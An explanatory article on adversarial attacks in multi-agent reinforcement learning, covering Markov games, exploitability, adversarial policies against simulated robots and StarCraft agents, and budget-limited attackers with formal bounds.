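# Adversarial attacks and adversarial training in multi-agent reinforcement learning

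## Several agents in one environment, and what it means to attack one of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following that policy. Most of the agents that researchers attack use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network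 computes the policy.

The usual model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A Markov game extends the model to several agents. Lloyd Shapley described such games in 1953 as stochastic games, and both names remain in use. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define one by a set of $N$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function $R^i$ for each agent $i$, and a discount factor. All agents choose their actions at the same time. The combination of their actions, the joint action, determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward that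 each of them receives. The value of a state $s$ for agent $i$ is then

$$V^i_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R^i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the joint action at step $t$ and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The second subscript makes attacks through other agents possible. A policy in a Markov game has no value of its own, only a value against (or alongside) particular other policies, and somebody else may choose those.

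Games fall into three groups based on how the agents are rewarded. In a competitive game, the agents' rewards usually sum to zero, so one side gains what the other loses. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward. Mixed games combine the two, as when two teams compete and each team's members share a reward. In many games, agents observe only part of the state, such as their own cards or a camera image, and act on that observation.

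### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can try to make an agent fail by interfering with its observations, its actions, the messages it receives or, while it is still learning, its rewards. The attacker can also act through another agent in the same environment without tampering with any of these.

The first attacks altered the victim's observations. They were adapted from attacks on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the predicted label. These attacks require access to the victim's sensors or software, and often more. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) argues that such attacks on teams may be unrealistic outside the laboratory because they assume the attacker can both edit the observations and read the victim's network weights.

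Attacks on actions interfere with how an agent carries out a decision, without changing the decision itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides to steer at one angle while the attacker makes the wheels turn at a slightly different one, putting the car in a traffic situation it did not choose. This kind of attack also requires access to the machine's internals, and *SUB-PLAY* (2024) dismisses direct manipulation of a victim's actions as impractical.

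When agents coordinate by exchanging messages, an attacker may intercept and rewrite a genuine message or send a false one. In *SoK*, a survey of 57 papers on attacks and defences, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) point out that people often cannot read the messages that trained agents exchange. An attacker may therefore not need to keep the changes small. *Finding the Weakest Link*, a later paper by the same three researchers, uses gradients, which measure how strongly the victim's network reacts to each input, to select the message, agent and moment most vulnerable to attack. These attacks do not work on teams that do not communicate, including those trained with many standard cooperative algorithms.

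An agent needs rewards only during training, so false rewards have no effect on an agent that no longer learns. Tampering with rewards during training corrupts the learning itself, which researchers call poisoning. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes reward poisoning, in which the attacker changes the reward before the learner receives it, from action poisoning, in which the attacker changes the action before it reaches the environment.

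*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested three of these attacks on teams in a simulated battle, and each led to different behaviour. When the attacker disturbed the states, the agents still tried to fight, but chaotically and without coordination. Agents whose rewards had the wrong sign ran from the enemy. When the attacker took over one team member's actions, that member hid behind the others while they fought and lost, then walked forward and was killed.

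The third case is an attack on actions for the agent whose actions the attacker seized. It is also an attack on that agent's teammates through another agent, since the only thing that has changed for them is how the seized agent behaves. Attacks through another agent are the subject here. The attacker controls one agent in the environment and trains it to make another agent, the victim, do badly. The resulting policy is called an adversarial policy. It is trained to lower the return of one particular victim and may be useless for anything else.

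This route is worth studying because it requires so little of the attacker. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, observe that pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving about in the world, not by adding noise to chosen pixels or making a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data but cannot alter the record of anyone else's orders. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, make the same point about air traffic control. To falsify the radar readings directly, an attacker would have to reach the sensor or break into the communication system, but a hijacked commercial drone could interfere with the radar from outside.

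Standen and colleagues agree that this is the most feasible of the attacks they survey, but they also call it the most difficult and the least effective, because the attacker has to find situations that can arise in ordinary play but that the victim has never learned to handle. This describes the task fairly, but the claim about effectiveness has weaker support. Only six of the 57 papers they survey deal with such attacks, and a survey cannot compare different attacks under equal conditions. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the results of Gleave and colleagues, whose attackers beat simulated humanoid robots after less than 3 percent of the training steps that the victims had needed.

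### The frozen victim as part of the environment

Most work on adversarial policies shares assumptions that Gleave and colleagues set out. The attacker can play against the victim any number of times and observe the victim's actions, but it has only black-box access, meaning it cannot read the victim's weights or activations. The victim is frozen, so its policy stays the same however often it loses.

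Gleave and colleagues defend freezing the victim as realistic, though it seems to favor the attacker. Developers commonly train a model and then deploy it with fixed weights. In safety-critical systems, they validate the model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. The assumption that the attacker can play against the victim without limit is harder to justify. It is reasonable when the attacker has a copy of the victim or the victim will play anyone, but less so when each attempt costs money or attracts attention.

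With these assumptions in place, the attacker's problem becomes much simpler. Take a game with two players, the attacker's agent $\alpha$ and the victim $\nu$. In state $s$ the attacker picks an action $a_\alpha$. The victim draws its own action $a_\nu$ from its fixed policy $\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$. The attacker has no say in the victim's draw and cannot predict it with certainty, which puts that draw on the same footing as any other chance event in the environment. Averaging over it gives a new transition function in which only the attacker's action appears:

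$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu).$$

The same averaging works for the reward. The resulting problem has states, one agent's actions, transitions, a reward and a discount factor, so it is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the victim is part of the environment.

Everything hangs on $\pi_\nu$ staying put. When several agents learn at once, each of them faces an environment that shifts as the others improve, and Zhang and colleagues note that this breaks the basis of most theory for single agents. Against a frozen victim $T_\alpha$ never moves, and the attacker can use any standard single-agent algorithm. It does have to learn by playing. Someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly still does not know what a given opponent will do next, and in the same way the attacker may know $T$ and still not know $T_\alpha$, because the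 victim's policy is hidden. (Some victims also have a memory. Its contents then belong to the state as well, and the attacker has to manage without seeing them.)

In a competitive game, the attacker can be rewarded for winning. In other settings, its reward can be the negative of the victim's, so that it gains whatever the victim loses. Liu and colleagues note that this puts the attacker and victim in a zero-sum contest, even if their agents were previously partners. They also let the attacker control its agent only part of the time, with an attack budget that sets how often.

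### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In game theory, the optimal policy in the attacker's decision process is called the best response to the victim, because it does best against that one fixed opponent. If every player's policy is a best response to the policies of all the others, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and none of them can gain by changing policy alone. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) credits Fink with proving in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game has at least one such equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. However, a game may have several equilibria, and finding even one can be hard.

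In two-player zero-sum games the idea is more useful, because an equilibrium policy there comes with a guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard result: each such game has a single value $v^*$, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least its side's value against any opponent whatever. A player with some other policy may get less. Exploitability measures how much less. If $V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$ is the victim's expected return, the victim's shortfall against its worst opponent is

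$$\delta(\pi_\nu)=v^*-\min_{\pi_\alpha}V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha).$$

Timbers and colleagues average this shortfall over both players. Liu and colleagues, who care only about the victim, drop $v^*$ and use $-\min_{\pi_\alpha}V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$. Both conventions rank two victims in the same game the same way, but the second has no natural zero, which suits attacks outside competitive games, where a perfect score may not exist. In driving, for instance, even the best possible policy depends on other drivers behaving well, and Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games for that reason.

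### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors shows how far ordinary performance and exploitability can diverge. It is about the smallest possible Markov game, with one state and one step. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the victim plays rock 50 percent of the time, paper 25 percent and scissors 25 percent. The table shows the results for three opponents who each repeat a single action.

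| Opponent always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Opponent's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

When the victim plays a copy of itself, it meets these three rows in the proportions 50, 25 and 25, so its average payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 per game. No mixture of the three rows can beat the best single row, so paper is the best response. Since the value of the game is 0, the victim's exploitability is 0.25. The equilibrium policy is to play each action a third of the time, which makes every row average 0 and leaves no opponent anything to gain.

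The tie against the copy was guaranteed, because in any symmetric zero-sum game a policy averages zero against itself, however bad it is. A player who always plays rock also ties with its copy, but loses every game to paper. Many strong game-playing agents are trained by self-play, that is, against current or past copies of themselves, and an even score in self-play doesn't measure exploitability. Further self-play may not remove the weakness either. A learner that always switched to the best response to its own latest policy would go from the 50-25-25 mixture to paper, then to scissors, then to rock, and then back to paper.

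Matches against other opponents are more informative, but still limited. Timbers and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy only ties with a player who always plays rock, even though the uniform policy has exploitability 0 and the other player has exploitability 1. They found the same pattern in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, when they trained an agent with A2C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched it against a policy very close to equilibrium. The near-equilibrium policy beat the agent, but won only about 30 percent as much as a best response would have. An equilibrium policy protects against exploitation but isn't designed to exploit its opponent's mistakes, so an agent can lose only narrowly to an excellent opponent and still have a large weakness.

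Finding that weakness requires computing the best response, which takes a pass through the entire game. Timbers and colleagues put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at around $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for any computer to go through. In practice, researchers train an attacker and record how much it wins. The true worst opponent does at least as well as any trained attacker, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability, and it can be far below the true value. In 2020 experiments by Timbers and colleagues on a simplified form of hold'em, the trained attacker recovered 99 percent of the exploitability of a victim that played at random, but only 69 percent for a victim that always called. An older method built on poker-specific rules recovered 65 percent for the random victim and 99 percent for the one that always called. Neither attacker was stronger in general, which is a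 good reason to try more than one before calling a victim safe.

A failed attack does not prove that an agent is sound. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a chess agent at different stages of its training. Their attacker beat an early version but failed against all later ones. The researchers suspected that the attacker, which started from scratch, never won by chance and so never received a reward to learn from. The later versions may have been sound, or they may have had faults that were too hard to find by chance.

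Exploitability alone doesn't show whether an agent plays badly in general or has one rare weakness, and the difference matters in practice. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who resigns on the first move are equally exploitable, because a worst-case opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

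## Attacking a victim through its opponent

Most later attacks build on experiments that Gleave and colleagues ran on simulated robots in 2019. They took both the victims and the games from a collection that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had made public the year before. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics. Each robot's input consists of the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Unless it touches the victim, an attacker can change that input only by moving its own body.

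In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner fails. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots meet in a round arena, and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. The attacker plays the blocker in You Shall Not Pass, the goalkeeper in Kick and Defend, and either robot in the two Sumo games.

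Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each robot trained against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, which should make it more robust to unfamiliar behaviour than training against only the latest version would.

### Training the attacker

Because the victim is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They started from a neural network with random weights and repeated one training cycle about 1,200 times.

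At the start of each cycle, the attacker plays the victim in eight copies of the simulator until it has collected 16,384 steps. It receives a reward only when a game ends, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It gets no separate reward for blocking, kicking or staying upright.

PPO then estimates which actions deserve credit for the result. A second network learns to predict the return from each state. The advantage of an action, $A_t$, is roughly the return that followed it minus the predicted return, so a positive advantage means the action turned out better than usual.

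In the last part of the cycle, PPO changes the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of action $a_t$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

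where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Gleave and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 percent more likely, making it more likely still earns nothing. The policy therefore changes only a little before the attacker goes back to play new games, and a few lucky wins can't throw it far off course.

The full run takes 20 million steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers from different random starting points and evaluated the best one over 1,000 games.

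An attacker rewarded only for the final result can have nothing to learn from if it almost never wins, which may have happened to the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues. An opponent taking random actions almost never wins in You Shall Not Pass either, but the attacker there evidently won often enough early on to learn.

### Winning without standing up

The attacker in You Shall Not Pass won 86 percent of its games, while the ordinary blocker from the public collection won 47 percent against the same runner. The attacker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, and it beat most kickers more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did.

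This trick cannot work in Sumo Humans, where a robot that falls loses at once. The attacker instead learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. For these two victims, an opponent from the public collection already gave a better lower bound on exploitability.

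The sumo results also depend on a change to the rules. Bansal and colleagues had scored a game as a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues scored such a game as a loss for the player that fell, so that attacks without physical contact would count.

Other groups have since repeated the attack in You Shall Not Pass with less success. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, found that the runner avoided defeat in 48 percent of games, so the attacker won 52 percent. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, measured 51 percent. These figures are barely above the ordinary blocker's 47 percent. Selection may explain part of the gap from the earlier 86 percent, which was the result for the best of five attackers. Losing half its games to a robot lying on the floor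 is still a serious fault in the runner, but an attacker who trains only once can't count on winning 86 percent.

### Blinding the victim

To beat the victims in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, the attacker has to find the right kind of unfamiliar behaviour. Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims would lose to any opponent unlike those they had met, using one that took random actions and one that applied no force. Both won less than 1 percent of games in each of these two environments. In Kick and Defend they won as often as 30 to 50 percent of the time, presumably because a goalkeeper also wins whenever the kicker misses.

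In a second test, Gleave and colleagues examined whether the attacker wins through what the victim observes or through physical interference. They made a blinded copy of the runner by replacing the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed values from a typical starting position. They did not retrain either side or change anything else.

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. But the blinded runner won 99 percent of games against the attacker, which had stopped it only by making it fall in reaction to what it saw.

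No single ranking of skill fits these players. The attacker beats the normal runner more often than the ordinary blocker does, but it almost never beats the blinded runner, which the ordinary blocker usually beats. Gleave and colleagues point out that sumo and football seem to be games in which better players reliably beat worse ones, and that self-play relies on this. The runner would also have done better against the attacker without information about its opponent's position, whereas a theorem shows that extra information never has negative expected value for an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

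### Changing what the attacker is rewarded for

PPO trains an agent to win and has no special means of looking for weaknesses in an opponent. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added one. Their attacker also tries to make the victim act differently from how it otherwise would, while changing what the victim observes as little as possible. At each step they compare what the victim observed and did next, $o_v$ and $a_v$, with what it would have observed and done if the attacker had acted differently, $\hat o_v$ and $\hat a_v$. The extra term is

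$$L_{ad}=\lVert \hat a_v-a_v\rVert_1-\lVert \hat o_v-o_v\rVert_1,$$

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The attacker maximizes the PPO objective plus $\lambda L_{ad}$.

The weight $\lambda$ changes from step to step. It is large when the part of the victim's input that describes the attacker strongly affects the victim's output. Wu and colleagues call this effect the victim's attention to the attacker and measure it with gradients, which are also used to explain which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. Since the attacker cannot read the victim's network, it trains a substitute that imitates the victim's choices and another network that predicts the victim's next observation. Both need records of what the victim observed and did. Wu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume the attacker has these records because both players observe the same environment,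 but the assumption fails in any game with private information.

In the MuJoCo games, this attacker won 60 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for the plain PPO attack. In a simulated version of the video game Pong, it won 100 percent, compared with 90. It also learned faster, reaching a 50 percent win rate in MuJoCo after 11 million training iterations instead of 20 million. The gain in win rate is modest, and the reasoning behind the attack has a weak point. Wu and colleagues assume that the victim's usual action is close to optimal, so pushing the victim toward a different action should make it play worse. But a flawed victim sometimes chooses badly without any push, and a different action might then be an improvement.

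Guo and colleagues started from another limitation of the plain attack, which maximizes only the attacker's own reward. In a zero-sum game that is the same as minimizing the victim's, but many practical games are not strictly zero-sum. Both players may receive the same reward for a draw, or earn points along the way for things that don't hurt the opponent. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, an attacker can collect rewards for building up its economy without troubling the victim at all. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the attacker to maximize the difference between the two values,

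$$V^{\alpha}_{\pi_\alpha}(s)-V^{\nu}_{\pi_\alpha}(s).$$

Both values have only the attacker's policy $\pi_\alpha$ as a subscript because the victim's policy is fixed. If the game is zero-sum, then $V^\nu=-V^\alpha$, so the difference is $2V^\alpha$ and the new objective has the same solution as the old one. The attacker has to know the victim's reward at each step, but it does not need to see the victim's observations.

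Improving this difference reliably was harder. When the attacker changes its policy, the victim's value changes by the victim's average advantage, summed over the states that the new policy visits. The attacker can't know those states before trying the new policy, so Guo and colleagues substitute the states that the old policy visited. They prove that the resulting error is at most a constant times the largest distance between the old and new policies in any state. If the attacker accounts for this error in each update, the difference never falls. Their implementation replaces the exact distance limit with PPO's clipping and estimates both values with neural networks, so the proof covers an idealized version of it.

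The benefit depended on the game. In StarCraft II, where the two players' rewards are only weakly related, the attacker's win rate rose from 31 percent with the plain attack to 98 percent. The gains were smaller in the MuJoCo games because raising the attacker's reward there already tends to lower the victim's. In Sumo Ants neither method produced many wins, but the new attacker learned to exploit a scoring rule rather than a weakness in the victim's policy. Under the rules Guo and colleagues used, a game was a draw if a player fell off the arena without touching its opponent, so the attacker jumped off. It avoided losing in about 88 percent of games, but most of these must have been draws, since the victim also avoided losing in 86 percent.

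Researchers designed all of these rewards by hand and used the same ones for every victim. Jiang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write them instead. In each of four rounds, the model proposed four reward functions, they trained an attacker on each, and the model used the training results to choose the best one as the starting point for the next round. They also trained a program to find the moments when a mistake by the victim does the most damage, and gave the attacker extra reward for disturbing the victim at those moments. Their attacker won 85 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 74 percent for the method of Guo and colleagues and 51 percent for the plain attack. In Sumo Humans, the figures were 65, 51 and 37 percent.

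The sumo reward written by GPT-4o gave points for an upright torso, control of the ring and unbalancing the opponent, all of which are good wrestling against any opponent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the attacker wrestling better in general rather than exploiting a weakness particular to this victim.

### Attackers with a partial view, and attackers outside the contest

The robots in the MuJoCo games can always see each other. In other environments, an obstacle may hide an opponent, an opponent may be out of sensor range, or the rules may keep some information private, as in poker. *SUB-PLAY* studies attackers with these limits. It also replaces the two players with two teams in a zero-sum contest. The attacker controls every member of one team and maximizes that team's total reward. The victims can see the whole state, so they have more information than the attacker.

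When what the attacking team can see keeps changing, training a single attacking policy may fail to converge or may converge to a poor policy. The attacker therefore splits the game into subgames by the number of victims in view, which gives $N+1$ subgames against a team of $N$ victims. With two victims, for example, the three subgames are those in which the attacker sees neither, one or both. It trains a separate policy for each subgame and switches between them during play as the number of visible victims changes.

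Some of these situations are rare, so their policies have little training data. To compensate, the attacker copies some of the recorded experience from each subgame into neighbouring ones, with probabilities fixed in advance. Against large teams, it can use coarser subgames to limit their number. In Predator-prey and World Communication, two simulated environments released by OpenAI, the method did better than the plain attack under all three kinds of limited view.

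An attacker may not even need to take part in the victim's contest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders, which neither compete nor cooperate with the victims and influence them only through the shared environment. Another car on the same road is an example. A bystander has no game to win, and Peng and colleagues assume that it cannot see the victims' rewards. They reward it for the ways in which the victims' task can go wrong:

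$$R_\alpha=\sum_j W_j R_j,$$

where each $R_j$ measures progress toward one kind of failure, such as damage to the victims or delay of their task, and the researchers set the weight $W_j$ by hand for each task.

The bystander cannot measure that progress at every step because it does not see the whole state, but it learns at the end of each episode whether the victims failed. Peng and colleagues train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to assign a reward to each step from the bystander's partial view. The rewards in an episode should add up to zero if the victims succeed and to a large value if they fail.

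The attack lowered victims' success rates in StarCraft II battles and in a driving simulator. In a StarCraft II battle between two teams of eight soldiers, the rate fell from 95 to 8 percent. On a highway with three victims and three attacking cars, it fell from 100 to 12 percent. At an intersection with a single victim, it fell from 72 to 28 percent.

Extra cars make a road harder to drive on whatever they do, so part of these drops could come from crowding. For a different purpose, Peng and colleagues also trained attackers with the kind of reward used in earlier attacks and kept everything else the same, which helps separate the effect of crowding from that of the attack. On the highway, those attackers lowered the success rate by about 25 percentage points, while the attackers with the new reward lowered it by about 90, so crowding explains at most a small part of that drop. At the intersection,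 the figures were 30 and 45 points, so crowding could explain more of the drop there. Neither comparison shows whether the bystanders confused the victims or just got in their way.

### Why the attacks work

According to *SUB-PLAY*, adversarial policies exist because victims learn by self-play, which does not guarantee an equilibrium in any finite amount of training. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker beat the runner more often than the ordinary blocker did. This would be impossible if the runner and the blocker had been in equilibrium, so the result is consistent with that explanation.

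This is a weak explanation, however, because any policy that an opponent can exploit is out of equilibrium by definition. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock is out of equilibrium too, and that weakness has nothing to do with confusing observations. Lack of equilibrium implies that a better opponent exists, but it doesn't explain why that opponent lies on the floor or why the runner does better without seeing it.

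Gleave and colleagues suggest that self-play, which changes both players gradually, can settle in a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change although a large one would help. A blocker that already stands and blocks would probably have to get much worse before it became good at winning from the floor, so self-play never leads it there. The attacker starts from random weights, so it has no existing strategy to unlearn. They also considered whether the victims had merely adapted too closely to their training partners, a known problem with agents that learn together, but rejected this because the victims beat a range of other opponents.

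How the victims use their observations offers a fuller explanation. Research on image classifiers suggests that networks often rely on features that predict the right answer on ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to alter. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the runner does something similar. The blinding test fits this well, since information about the opponent's position helps the runner against an ordinary blocker but badly hurts it against the attacker. They also found that a copy of the runner retrained to resist the attacker did somewhat worse than the original against the ordinary blocker.

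Guo and colleagues repeated the blinding test in five games, setting the victim's information about its opponent to zero. The table shows how often the victim won or drew.

| Game | Plain attack, victim sees | Plain attack, victim blinded | Guo and colleagues' attack, victim sees | Guo and colleagues' attack, victim blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45% | 97% | 14% | 94% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48% | 97% | 26% | 98% |
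| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 53% | 67% |
| Sumo Ants | 91% | 95% | 86% | 87% |
| StarCraft II | 64% | 98% | 2% | 24% |

Blinding the victim makes the attackers in Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass almost completely ineffective, so nearly all their wins come from manipulating what the victim observes. In Sumo Ants, blinding changes very little, as one would expect, since the attacker gets its draws by jumping off the arena.

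In StarCraft II, the attacker trained by Guo and colleagues still beat the blinded victim in 76 percent of games. Blindness alone does not make this victim helpless, since it avoided defeat in 98 percent of games against the plain attacker. Guo and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits the victim more strongly. But the figures fit at least as well with an attacker that has learned to play StarCraft well against this victim and wins most of its games without confusing it. Both would be called attacks, and a win rate does not distinguish them.

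Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in a victim's network, which are the outputs of its internal units, while the victim played an ordinary opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to rate how typical the activations were when the victim played others. The attacker produced the least typical activations, but the random opponent's were only slightly more typical, even though that opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or in sumo. In Sumo Humans, some ordinary opponents also produced activations as unusual as the random opponent's. Unusual activations therefore accompany the attack but are not enough to make a victim fail.

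Another proposed explanation is the size of the victim's input. Image classifiers seem to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions (consist of more numbers). Gleave and colleagues expected the same of robots and compared the two sumo games. An attacker with a humanoid body controls 24 of the numbers in its victim's input, while one with an ant's body controls 15. As they had predicted, the attacker won far less often in Sumo Ants.

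Two bodies are weak evidence for a general rule, and these two differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one, whatever it observes. In the repeated blinding test, hiding the attacker from the victim raised the victim's rate of wins and draws in Sumo Humans by only 3 percentage points against the plain attack and 14 against the stronger one. Blinding also deprives the victim of information it needs, which could hide a larger effect. Still, if manipulated observations explain so few of the attackers' wins in Sumo Humans, they are unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two bodies.

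Other games show that input size isn't decisive. The humanoid attackers in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans have the same body, but only the one in You Shall Not Pass can fall down without losing, and lying on the ground worked best. How many joints an attacker can move freely may matter more than how many the victim observes. In the Pong game that Wu and colleagues used, the victim's input is 13 numbers, four of which describe the attacker, and even the plain attack won 90 percent of the time. The attacker may have won by playing Pong well, so these wins don't rule out a link between large inputs and manipulated observations. A better test would keep the game and the body the same, train victims that observe more or fewer of their opponent's joints, and attack each one.

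## Limiting the attacker

The attackers described so far had complete control of their agents. This assumption fits some threats, since nobody can stop an opponent in an online game from making its own character lie down. In other cases it overstates what an attacker can do, and agents can also learn poorly when they train against an attacker that is too powerful.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a hijacker who meets resistance, so the machine still behaves partly as its owner intended. Attackers are also limited by physics, since a driver who wants to cause a crash can brake only as hard as the tyres allow. Others hold back to avoid being noticed. Liu and colleagues point out that a still image is enough to reveal an unlimited attacker like those of Gleave and colleagues. If an observer can stop the contest, an attacker that wins by lying on the floor may succeed only once.

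An attacker that is too strong can also prevent the victim from learning during training. If the attacker can ruin the result whatever the victim does, every action scores the same, and the victim can't learn which actions help it resist. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in a simulated task where a cart has to swing a pole upright and earns a reward only when it succeeds. An attacker pushing at full strength from the start could easily keep the cart from ever succeeding, and victims trained that way performed notably badly.

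A victim that withstands limited attackers may still lose to attackers that the limit rules out. Researchers who intend a limit to describe real attackers therefore need evidence about those attackers. Some limits are only training aids, though, and researchers can judge those by testing the trained victim against an attacker without limits.

### Partial control

Liu and colleagues model the hijacker who meets resistance by letting chance decide who is in charge. Write $\hat\pi_\alpha$ for the agent's normal policy and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ for the attacker's. At each step the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability $\varepsilon$ and its normal policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so its actual policy is the mixture

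$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)+\varepsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(a\mid s).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget. A budget of 0 means no attack, and a budget of 1 gives the attacker the full control that Gleave and colleagues assumed. The attacker chooses $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ to minimize the victim's value under the mixture, so it must plan for the many steps on which the normal policy acts.

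This model requires a normal policy to fall back on, which a hijacked drone has but an opponent who was hostile from the start lacks. The model also assumes that control is decided independently at random at every step. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the attacker controls about 100 steps of a 500-step game, but they are scattered. The probability that it controls the next ten steps in a row is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Someone who breaks into a machine is more likely to hold it for a while and then lose it. Partial control therefore fits a faulty radio link that lets through an occasional false command better than a break-in, and it practically excludes any attack that depends on a long uninterrupted movement. Another kind of limit caps the number of steps the attacker controls and lets the attacker choose them. Researchers have used it mainly in attacks on cooperative teams.

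### What a small budget guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that a small budget limits the damage. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of the starting state, $\pi_\nu$ the victim's fixed policy, and $V_\rho(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$ the victim's expected discounted return when the other agent follows $\pi_\alpha$. The difference that the attack makes to the victim satisfies

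$$\big|V_\rho(\pi_\nu,\hat\pi_\alpha)-V_\rho(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

A similar bound covers how much the attack changes which states the game passes through. Let $d(s)$ be the share of time that the game spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted: $d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t P(s_t=s)$, where $P(s_t=s)$ is the probability of being in $s$ at step $t$. If $\hat d$ is this distribution without the attack and $d$ is the distribution with it, then

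$$\lVert \hat d-d\rVert_1\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side adds up the absolute differences over all states. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no state in common.

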